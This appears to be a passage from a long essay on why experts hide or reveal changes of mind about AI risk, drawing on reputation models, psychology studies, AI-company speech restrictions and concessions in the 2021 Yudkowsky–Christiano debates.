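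The benefit is small. Decisions are right about 79.2% of the time under this rule and 78.9% when the forecaster always sees her colleague's forecast. Complete secrecy does worse than both, with over ten fewer correct decisions per thousand than the rule, because seeing a disagreement encourages weak forecasters to revise. So although agreement can stop someone revising, this is not a general argument for keeping forecasters apart. The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Lukyanov finds that complete secrecy does better than the selective rule if overlooking a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

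The model assumes that the two forecasters gather their evidence independently. People in the same camp on AI risk have often read the same essays and talked to the same people, so an ally's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in the model. If they treat that agreement as independent, they will stick to their first answers more firmly than they should.

Weak forecasters in the example stop hiding conflicts, even without feedback, if they care enough about being right at the end. Being right must be worth at least a little over 40% of the difference in value between a reputation as certainly weak and one as certainly strong. But once a colleague has agreed with her first answer, a weak forecaster who cares more about being right is more likely to repeat it, because it is then more likely to be right than the alternative.

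### More to lose

Established experts may behave differently from newcomers. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a risky course or a safe one. If someone follows the risky advice, everyone sees whether it worked, and her reputation rises or falls. If she recommends the safe course, nobody learns anything about her, so her reputation stays the same.

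She recommends the risky course only if she thinks it likely enough to succeed. If success brings no bonus, the probability she needs is the reputation she would lose by failing, divided by the sum of that loss and the reputation she would gain by succeeding. A newcomer who could gain or lose 10 points needs a probability of 50%. A celebrated expert who could gain only 5 points or lose 45 needs 90%.

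Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude that higher reputation makes advice more cautious as long as the penalty for failure grows enough relative to the reward for success. The result depends mainly on this condition, and they give counterexamples in which it fails and the pattern can reverse. People are also more likely to follow a well-known expert's advice, but this does not change the threshold, because it makes both visible success and visible failure more likely.

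The model is about risky and safe advice, so it applies to a change of mind only when the new view is easier to test than the old one. For example, someone who has long said that AI might become dangerous one day takes a risk by naming a year, as does someone who has called the danger remote and then names the achievement that would prove her wrong.

*Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) studies how giving advice can expose an expert's competence. An expert can say "do this" or "do this if such-and-such happens". The conditional advice is better if she is competent, but it also gives the audience evidence of whether she is. In one example, she has a 25% chance of being competent. The audience raises that to 37.5% if her conditional advice turns out right and lowers it to about 6% if it turns out wrong. An expert who fears losing reputation more than she values gaining it may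 prefer the simple advice, even though she wants the audience to choose well.

Saying nothing is safer still. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) presents a model in which any prediction lowers an analyst's reputation in the short run, and later predictions lower it more, while silence gradually improves it. An expert on AI risk who has privately changed her mind can likewise write about something else, which protects her from looking either inconsistent or stubborn.

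### If nobody can check the answer

Li and Lukyanov both assume that the truth eventually becomes known. For some claims about AI, this happens quickly. People who predicted what AI would be unable to do in mathematics have already found out whether they were right. Within a few years, events will also test Patel's new date for superintelligence. A commentator who revises her view early on questions like these can hope to benefit, as a strong forecaster does in Lukyanov's example.

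Predictions about whether AI will cause human extinction are harder to check. A sceptic who says it won't happen this century can't be fully vindicated until the century ends, and if it does happen, nobody will be left to credit those who warned of it. Shorter-term forecasts are only a limited help. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year and someone who gives 0.1% both expect a year without one. If the year passes without a takeover, the odds that the second person is the better forecaster rise by a factor of only about 1.1.

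Strong experts lose their selfish reason to reverse if the audience never learns the truth. In Lukyanov's example, they reverse because they expect the audience to find out that their first answer was wrong. When the audience sees only the two reports, repeating earns a strong expert the same reputation as a weak one, however good her new evidence is. If repeating earns even a slightly better reputation than reversing, every expert who cares only about reputation will repeat. That leaves either the balance in the opening example, where only conscience keeps strong experts honest, or a state in which nobody reverses and the audience learns nothing from a repeated view.

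Warnings are also hard to check when people act on them. In *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026), an adviser warns that a project will need an unusually intensive approach. If a team tries the ordinary approach, everyone learns whether she was right. If it follows her advice, the project succeeds whether or not she was right, and people get only occasional evidence about her judgement. The adviser can even gain by holding back a project for a while, so that the next team never learns the ordinary approach and gives up less by following her advice. A weak adviser's reputation can survive for a long time this way. Lashkery and Lukyanov have firms and research supervisors in mind, but warnings about AI raise the same problem. If AI developers take strict precautions and no disaster follows, the concerned camp can credit the precautions and the sceptical camp can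 say that they were unnecessary.

Li's other assumptions do not all fit the AI debate equally well. Later evidence is probably better, since people can now study powerful AI systems that were only hypothetical fifteen years ago. Li's result requires that the best thinkers have gained more from this evidence than the rest, and it is unclear whether they have. It also requires that experts know how good they are. On a question that has never been settled before, they have no record of past successes to judge themselves by, and Li finds that experts in that position gain by being consistent.

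Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers does not remove the incentive. Li considers experts who can report any probability, and points out that weak ones will choose a number a strong expert might have given. They will not admit that they think both answers are equally likely, because that would show that their evidence is useless. A precise figure for the risk of catastrophe may therefore reflect how confident an expert wants to appear.

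### How audiences judge a change of mind

The audiences in these models make perfect statistical inferences and care only about competence. Real audiences also care whether someone is honest, brave or loyal, and psychologists have tested some of their reactions.

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, to imagine that an independent laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding, either one of their own that they were proud of or another scientist's. In the scenario, the original scientist then responded online, either admitting to having probably been wrong or doubting the new study and insisting that the effect was real. Participants answered 15 questions about the damage to that scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher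 scores meaning more damage.

Those who imagined their own finding expected an average of 2.87, and those who judged someone else gave 2.24. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication will hurt them. But the first group predicted what other scientists would think, while the second reported what they themselves would think, and people may overestimate how forgiving they are.

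Participants who judged someone else rated scientists who admitted error more favorably than those who did not, by 2.09 to 2.38. The difference was largest for opinions of the original finding, such as whether its author had used questionable methods. Admitting error did not reliably affect whether people would want to work with the scientist.

The evidence that scientists misjudge how much admitting error harms their reputation is much weaker. Their expectations differed reliably from observers' reactions on only one of five measures, suspicion of the scientist's other work. They expected an admission to increase suspicion somewhat, but observers were somewhat less suspicious of scientists who admitted error. On the other measures, they mostly seemed to expect an admission to make little difference. Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited many participants through Twitter, where supporters of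 replication may have been overrepresented, and nobody in the study had a real career at stake.

Another psychology paper, *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022), notes that some studies suggest researchers are right to fear for their reputations after a failed replication. Even if a failed replication does damage a researcher's reputation, admitting error may still be the best response.

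The models and this experiment conflict less than they appear to. In the models, an expert repeats herself to conceal evidence that only she has seen. The imaginary scientist had nothing to conceal, because the failed replications were already public. Refusing to accept them could only make her look stubborn or dishonest. The models therefore imply that an expert on AI risk has more reason to hide a change of mind if it came from a private conversation or a second reading of an argument than if it came from news everyone has seen. Aaronson and Patel both announced their changes of mind after public news.

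Politicians who change their minds look more hypocritical if they first defended their position on moral rather than practical grounds. This finding comes from 15 studies that Kreps, Laurin and Merritt ran for their 2017 paper *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*. According to the University of Utah, where Kreps worked, the studies described leaders who had changed their position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, reports that even people who agreed with the leader's new position saw hypocrisy, though not every study gave a significant result. Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* adds that two of the explanations a leader might offer made the change look more courageous but no less hypocritical.

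These studies compare two kinds of people who changed their minds, so they don't show whether either kind would have done better by keeping their original view. In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, the philosopher Fritz (2023) also objects that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. Readers of Aaronson's essay, for example, could see what had changed his mind and that he had little to gain by flattering Yudkowsky.

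The moral studies still matter for AI risk because people argue about it in moral terms as well as in probabilities. Someone who has put the risk at 10% can move to 3% with little embarrassment. But for someone who has called AI developers reckless with children's lives, or called the other side's warnings a cynical scare, a change of that size means withdrawing a moral accusation.

Kellogg Insight's *surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* describes newer research by Jacob Teeny of Northwestern University, who found that the more certain a person sounds at first, the more a later contradiction surprises people and the more hypocritical it looks. In advice he wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Teeny recommends describing the arguments that changed one's mind, or becoming known as someone who changes it for good reasons. Experts who hedge and state their conditions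 in advance should therefore find it easier to update later. But if confident people attract more attention, experts have an incentive to sound certain at first, and a commentator may build a following with statements that will be hard to withdraw later.

The gain depends largely on who is watching. Fetterman and Sassenberg summarise experiments from the 1970s in which Cialdini and his colleagues had people give way in a short argument. Onlookers judged them more harshly for yielding, but the person who had persuaded them judged them more kindly. Those who yielded had put up little resistance, which may partly explain the onlookers' harsher judgment. An expert who concedes in a public debate about AI pleases one opponent, but she does so in front of thousands of onlookers, many of whom wanted her to win.

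## What do communities and employers discourage people from saying?

Those onlookers may include the expert's employer, her funders and many of her friends. Fear of displeasing them may stop her from saying what she thinks, and belonging to their group may also shape her views.

### Hiding a view and protecting it

The economist Timur Kuran called the first of these preference falsification. In his definition, which Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes, a private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure, and she falsifies it by expressing a different one in public. According to *Private Truths, Public Lies*, The New Republic's review of Kuran's book, she weighs how much she wants each outcome, how others will treat her, and the satisfaction of speaking her mind. One person's voice seldom decides a large controversy, so she mostly weighs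 the satisfaction of speaking her mind against how others will treat her.

Her choice also affects the next person's. Suppose 100 employees of an AI company all privately want it to slow down. One will say so whatever happens, a second will once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up speaking. But if the second employee is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues, only the first speaks, even though private opinion about AI is the same in both cases. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise.

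People can face pressure to understate their worry about AI or to overstate it. An engineer who is alarmed by her company's product may tell a journalist that it is under control, and an employee of a safety charity who has come to think the risk is tiny may still sign its open letter. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), a survey of social media users, respondents on average agreed that their public opinions differ from their private ones, and 29% reported exaggerating their true opinions. But most people don't necessarily give in to pressure to conform. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites evidence that even in autocracies, people may falsify their preferences less than scholars commonly assume.

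Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has a theory of how groups can influence belief itself. The theory, called identity-protective cognition, holds that people assess evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they care about. In an experiment that he and three colleagues first reported in 2013, about 1,100 Americans had to interpret a small table of numbers. Some saw data on whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others saw data on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly. On the handgun table, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was wider for them than for people who were bad with numbers. If skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their side, expertise may make a debate worse.

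That finding now looks doubtful. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had earlier objected that political groups differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties. Someone who distrusts a surprising table because it contradicts everything else she has read may be reasoning well.

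The objection applies fully to AI risk. A researcher who has spent ten years in the safety community has friends who share her view, and she has also read what they have read. If she rejects a sceptic's argument, the reason could be her friendships or her reading. The same is true of a computer scientist whose colleagues all regard talk of extinction as science fiction.

As with the wish to look consistent, an anonymous questionnaire would reveal preference falsification but not identity-protective cognition.

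*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models a further possibility, that people stop forming their own judgements. When an employee asks why a routine is safe, her colleagues can't tell whether she is being diligent or hostile. Suppose 5 such questions come from habitual troublemakers. If sincere colleagues ask another 40, any given question has an 89% chance of being sincere. If they ask only 5, the chance falls to 50%, and asking starts to look like opposition. Fewer people then make the effort to maintain their own judgement. Protecting dissenters brings out the doubts people already have, but in the model a group rebuilds the habit of questioning only slowly. An outsider who sees only the group's silence may be unable to tell whether its members are hiding their doubts or never formed any.

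### Permission to speak

Employees of large AI companies often need permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts. In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that companies give this permission to people they trust not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast. He thought a researcher who used an interview to call the whole industry reckless would probably lose the permission but keep the job. He was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. He acknowledged that anyone who assumed he had said everything he thought on a recent podcast might draw some wrong conclusions.

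A former OpenAI researcher recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, though looking back he could often find nothing concrete worth fearing. An Anthropic employee said that he regularly expressed his worries inside the company with little social penalty, but did not expect this to be true at other companies.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees from ever criticising the company or mentioning the restriction. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the clause and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released most former employees from the terms. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI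 and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to abandon such agreements. California has since passed a law protecting some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks.

Until Piper's report, outsiders could have mistaken a former employee's silence for contentment, because the agreement's signers had to keep its existence secret. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on current employees who tried to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

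### Leaving, and speaking without leaving

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had also changed his mind about general AI, which he once thought was decades away. If he had stayed at Google, the public might have learned of this change later or in vaguer terms.

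When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers in the industry soften their language for the press to sound sensible, but that he heard the same people express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

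Hubinger and Marks confirm the fear, but in their quoted replies neither mentions anyone softening it for the press. Outsiders have only Coxon's word for that, and he did not name the people he was describing.

Critics suspect instead that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would shut out competitors. Coxon's finances are some evidence against this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI.

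David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company. In an essay in The Atlantic, he complained that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also told NPR that OpenAI's culture was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's resignation doesn't show when he formed these views. He may have held them for years while he wrote the company's reports, or the security incidents of 2026 may have persuaded him.

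Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions earlier reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Even a justified dismissal might make colleagues more careful about what they say.

Hubinger publicly gave an alarming estimate of AI risk and kept his job, so employees can sometimes do this without resigning. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stresses that his estimate was personal and that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower. But Anthropic's chief executive also warns of the danger, and Hubinger said alongside his estimate that the company was trying its best. A similar statement would probably get an employee into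 more trouble at a company whose leaders call the risk imaginary.

Christiano's interview in November is a stronger counterexample. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, and Patel introduced him as speaking "as a private citizen". He argued that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which would constrain OpenAI. Speaking as a private citizen let him say this without committing the company. A junior employee could do the same, but she would still have to answer to a manager.

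These statements suggest the pressure has eased. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. An employee who says nothing in late 2026 is therefore more likely to be unconvinced or uninterested than one who said nothing in 2023.

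### The argument over candour

In a 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe accused much of the safety community of lying. They had talked to many people who thought development of human-level AI should ideally stop but, considering a stop infeasible, promoted milder measures and kept the stronger view to themselves. Although these people avoided saying anything false, Leahy and Gabe argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They said it also isolated anyone who did call for a stop, because politicians could be told that most safety experts disagreed.

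They mainly criticized support for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise particular safety measures as their models become more capable. They called Christiano the "loudest silence". He answered that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

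Another commenter denied that the people under attack held that belief. To support this, he gave rough estimates of the risk of catastrophe under different policies, but warned that he had not considered the numbers carefully.

| Policy | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| His overall estimate | 35% |
| A US executive order pausing the scaling of models | 25% |
| A good regulator enforcing something like responsible scaling | 5% |
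| An international halt of ten years or more, including chip production | 3% |

On these figures, a regulator would achieve nearly as much as a worldwide halt and much more than a simple pause, so someone with these estimates could sincerely promote the regulator. This answers the charge about policy but not the one about risk, because a reader who saw only the phrase "pragmatic middle ground", which Christiano's organisation had used for its proposal, would be unlikely to guess that a supporter put the risk at 35%. The commenter agreed that people and organisations, especially AI companies, should state their views on the risk clearly.

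A third commenter had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants. He guessed that many of them worried most about an AI takeover but talked mainly about AI-designed biological weapons, which sounded more credible. He would not call this lying unless someone asked them directly about takeover and they understated their concern. Either way, readers of their public statements would get the wrong idea of what worries them most. Kuran describes people who hide their views to avoid disapproval, but these people also do it to win influence for their cause.

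Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that this caution fails even as a tactic. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggestion anyone made was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also approached seven national security professionals about his and Yudkowsky's book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

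These are a campaigner's anecdotes, told while he was asking readers to order the book, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment on it. Soares described a disagreement with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. After the governor vetoed it, the friend thought a milder bill might have passed, whereas Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger. Soares acknowledged that both had read the same events as support for what they already believed. The response to the book later moved the friend slightly towards Soares's view of what politicians would tolerate, but didn't convince the friend that the bill should have been bolder.

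Some safety researchers replied that a speaker who treats a contested claim as obvious puts people off, and that politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had become more capable. One gave a reason for hedging other than timidity. He thought that, at a risk of about 25%, a badly designed stop could easily make matters worse, so he could not honestly demand a stop without saying what kind.

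In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau later made the same demand of AI company employees who privately favour a ban. The Google DeepMind researcher who had described the media rules disagreed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and did not think every plan short of one was doomed. He asked critics to consider that people like him might just disagree with them. Both explanations apply to him, because he admits to holding back in interviews and also rejects the position that critics suspect him of hiding.

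### Pressures on sceptics

People who work on AI safety can have financial reasons to avoid saying either that the danger is small or that it can't be averted. Safety charities rely on donors who believe in the danger, so an employee who stopped believing in it might lose her job and some of her friends. But donors also want to fund research that could work. A reader of the 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky and his colleagues remarked that many people's jobs and funding depend on his most pessimistic arguments being false.

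Sceptics have similar stakes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They opened a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares by noting that critics say their work is destroying the world. If they came to agree with those critics, they would have to condemn their own company. Their stake doesn't show that their arguments are wrong, and people who already think AI is safe are more likely to found such a company.

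People at AI companies who doubt the danger sometimes say so openly. In the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's essay, an OpenAI employee wrote that superintelligence had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, and that he felt good about speeding up AI. That view suits his employer. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, a junior employee at Anthropic who thinks the danger is exaggerated may have more reason to stay quiet, though no such person has come forward.

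People outside the two camps also commonly leave out some of what they think. Dean Ball, a commentator who has advised the Trump administration on AI, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he first defended freely available AI models because he feared a few companies would become too powerful. In public he had talked more about innovation and the spread of technology. He believed those arguments too, and chose them because they made sense to people at the time, but refuting them would not have addressed his main reason.

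Politicians used to have good reason to look unworried. In 2025 Soares complained that none of the members of Congress who privately praised his book would endorse it publicly. That year Senator Ted Cruz argued that regulation would put the United States behind China, and he sounded dismissive when he asked Elon Musk about killer robots. Lichtenberg reports that Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's resignation. Cruz may have changed his mind, felt freer to voice an old worry, or noticed what voters now wanted to hear.

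Lichtenberg applies the availability cascade, an idea Kuran developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. When a warning spreads this widely, a columnist who privately thinks extinction far-fetched may find it easier to sound concerned, so a wave of public conversions is not necessarily more sincere than the earlier silence.

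### Praise for admitting error

Many people in the concerned camp belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, and which praises people for changing their minds. In his 2007 essay "The Importance of Saying 'Oops'", Yudkowsky criticised executives at the failed energy company Enron for admitting only small mistakes, and argued that people who concede only small errors make only small changes. In "Cached Selves" (2009), Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk warned that even casual statements can shape what a person later believes, because people like to be consistent, and suggested habits to guard against this. The evidence for some of the psychology they relied on has since weakened, but they identified the problem of public commitment long before most of today's debates.

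Among people who share this norm, conceding a point should do less harm to a person's reputation and may even earn respect. That rewards people for being seen to change their minds, which is easiest when the point is minor. The commenter with the 35% estimate first wrote that calling a proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" does not imply that nothing better exists. When someone objected, he said instead that it doesn't strongly imply this, and regretted not having listed his points of agreement earlier. He did not withdraw his judgement that Leahy and Gabe's essay was misleading, and he may have had no reason to, since the objection addressed only one phrase and not the rest of his case.

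Some people in the same discussions reported larger changes of mind. The researcher who remembered a vague fear at OpenAI wrote that he used to favour quiet influence inside companies but now agreed with Soares. He now thought that most people who worry about bad publicity are simply watching one another, so a few people who speak honestly can change what everyone else dares to say. Someone else admitted that he had sometimes called a stop naive when he actually wished for one, and said he was trying to be clearer.

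Both changed their minds about how to talk about the risk, which they could do without leaving the community or doubting its purpose. A member who decided that the risk is negligible would lose much more, and praise for open-mindedness might not make up for it. A handful of comments cannot show how often that happens, or how many members have reconsidered the main question and honestly reached the same answer.

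Yudkowsky once reversed a core position. As a young man he wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, and expected that anything that intelligent would also be good. He later called this a grave mistake and described it at length in public. But he changed his mind before LessWrong existed, when he had no large following to disappoint.

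## What do people concede in recorded debates on AI risk?

By 2021 Yudkowsky had a large following, and he spent part of that autumn arguing in writing with researchers who worried about AI but were less pessimistic than he was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the conversations, which by one reader's count total almost 199,000 words. His main opponents were Christiano; Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI; and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety.

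The first log, a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky that Soares moderated, opens with an account of the editing. The conversation took place on Discord, a chat service, and the editors describe the transcripts as a complete record of several channels. They say they corrected typing errors, reworded a handful of confusing sentences, reordered some messages and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, but removed nothing else of substance. MIRI is Yudkowsky's own institute, so this account comes from one side of the debate, though the other participants could have objected if the editors had cut a concession.

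Yudkowsky asked anyone summarising the debate to report what he said in reply to a particular person, and not to say what his "main" argument was, because that would be a guess about his state of mind. The same caution applies to concessions, since someone who types "fair enough" may not have changed his credence.

All four men took the risk seriously enough to work on it, so we can't tell from the logs how a sceptic like Pinker would have responded to the same arguments. Because the passages are a selection from such a long record, they show which kinds of concession occurred but not how often they did.

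### Five kinds of concession

- **A local point.** The speaker accepts a correction, or one step of the other side's argument.
- **An error in an old forecast.** The speaker admits to having predicted something wrongly.
- **Credit to events.** The speaker says that something in the world changed their mind.
- **Credit to the opponent's argument.** The speaker says that the other person's reasoning changed their mind.
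- **A change in the headline view.** The speaker gives a new answer to the main question, which here is how likely AI is to end in catastrophe.

A remark can belong to two of these kinds, as when someone says that recent events proved an old forecast wrong. Admitting an error doesn't always bring the speaker closer to the opponent's view, since the right answer may be further from that view than the speaker's first answer was.

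### Local points

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by Christiano. The essay predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so people would see AI transforming the world before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky and Christiano then argued about the essay for several hours.

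Yudkowsky's commentary was scathing, but he conceded several points. Christiano had argued that the first general-purpose AI systems would be weaker than humans, and Yudkowsky called this very plausible. He also allowed that a company might sell superhuman translation for six months before the world ended, and he sketched a way for fairly crude AI to double the world economy over four years. After each of these last two concessions, he added in capital letters that everyone still dies. He could concede these points because his conclusion didn't depend on them.

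In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah tried to find out which points Yudkowsky's overall view depended on. They were discussing Shah's draft summary of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument". Shah accepted the objection but asked whether refuting the argument would greatly change Yudkowsky's view, or make almost no difference because it was one of several independent arguments. Listeners need to know this to judge how much a concession weakens the speaker's overall position.

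Shah said he was in "violent agreement" with a large part of Yudkowsky's case. He agreed that AI systems would come to make plans with enormous effects, that such plans require reasoning about consequences, and that this kind of reasoning is a major source of danger. He did not say that he had ever thought otherwise, so this may not have been a concession. He remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he thought imperfect safety methods might raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal, AI systems might turn out to have good enough goals without much effort, and people might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects.

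Ngo asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had made, arguing that powerful theories usually make some. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was judging something like probability theory by the standards of something like Newtonian gravity. Ngo agreed to stop using the word "powerful" and said he stood by his later comments more than his claims in the original debate. He still wanted predictions, but now as evidence that Yudkowsky's concept was clear enough to predict anything at all.

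Christiano conceded a point about evolution to Yudkowsky in a conversation that November. Yudkowsky argued that human intelligence had appeared in one species, which then took over, and that this looked more like his own picture of AI than like Christiano's picture of close competition. Christiano agreed, but still found the comparison unpersuasive because companies can raise money and hire people in large coalitions that beat small ones, and nothing in evolution corresponds to this.

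### Errors in old forecasts

Yudkowsky's most striking admissions concern his earlier dispute with Hanson. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander recalls that thousands of blog readers followed the dispute in 2008. Hanson expected an AI revolution as gradual as the agricultural and industrial ones, with inventions building on each other over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve itself very rapidly once it became good enough.

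In the September conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that events between 2015 and 2020 had gone even further in his direction than he had expected, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". He was admitting an error, but the admission moved him further from Hanson's position and no closer to Christiano's. Christiano disagreed with this account and thought that Yudkowsky's views, as far as they had implied anything about those years, had been much more wrong than right.

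Yudkowsky explained the error in another session with Ngo. He said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his best answer to Hanson's objections, and so had missed the duller possibility that developers would get powerful AI by putting far more computing power into fairly simple programs. He traced the mistake to the audience, which had been nodding along to Hanson. He had thought about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the listeners, but too little about how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction. In November he told Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the foundation Open Philanthropy, that arguing with Hanson had made him much too conservative about how soon powerful AI would come.

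If he is right, public argument changed his mind for the worse. Audience pressure drew him towards the moderate position, though one might have expected it to harden his own. But he was recalling events from 13 years earlier, and this was a fairly comfortable thing to admit, since it implies that he would have done better to trust himself.

Some of Yudkowsky's other admissions weakened his earlier case for a sudden jump in AI ability. He used to argue that AI would pass very quickly from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein, because the gap in intelligence between them is so small compared with the gap between humans and other animals. In a later log with Ngo, he thought the range a little wider, because programs that play the board game Go had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone in the world. He also took more seriously some research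 suggesting that human minds had evolved noticeably in the last few thousand years, and called this a more gradualist line of thinking than his earlier one.

Yudkowsky expected governments to do nothing useful about advanced AI, and cited their failures during the Covid pandemic. Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose extremely severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't forecast them, and hadn't even realised that they were an option. He still concluded that reality is much worse than people imagine when they picture governments handling a problem well. This one surprise was perhaps too little to outweigh the failures he had listed, but it favoured Ngo's side of the argument.

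Christiano's clearest admission was about business. He had expected Google to compete harder with Nvidia in selling AI chips, and said in September that he thought he was "just wrong about that". He also conceded that he had lost a bet against Nvidia, because he had moved most of his Nvidia investment into other chip companies, which rose by 50% over the year while Nvidia rose by 70%. He added that this only made him like the bet more for the following year, which could reflect either a sound judgement that Nvidia had become overpriced or stubbornness.

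### Events and arguments

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much Christiano's arguments for gradual progress had shifted his credences. Yudkowsky said he did not remember them shifting his credences at all. He said he had shifted a lot because of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and the rise of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind today's AI.

This may partly be a refusal to give an opponent credit, since people tend to remember themselves favorably. But Yudkowsky also asked what Christiano's arguments contained that the events hadn't already taught him. Suppose an argument says that AI will improve a great deal before it can improve itself. Someone who doubts it until AlphaZero appears will credit AlphaZero, and will then find little left in the argument to persuade them. They may end up with the same credence as someone who heard the argument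 in 2010, believed it, and credits it for their view.

Debaters can give an opposing view some credit when one of its supporters predicted an event in advance. Ngo asked whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. Yudkowsky did not think it was enough to show that developers could reach human-level AI just by building larger versions of the same system.

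In a dispute over a program called EfficientZero, even a small concession came slowly. On 3 November Yudkowsky pointed to reports that the program had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, whereas MuZero, a well-known DeepMind program, had trained on 200 million. He suggested that the result, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI. Christiano, who expected steady improvement wherever many people were working hard on a problem, denied that it did.

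Yudkowsky then shared an outside estimate that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames to reach the same level of play. Christiano replied that fourfold, twofold and fourfold gains in successive years would not be extraordinary. Two days later, Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn his claim at that point. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view at all.

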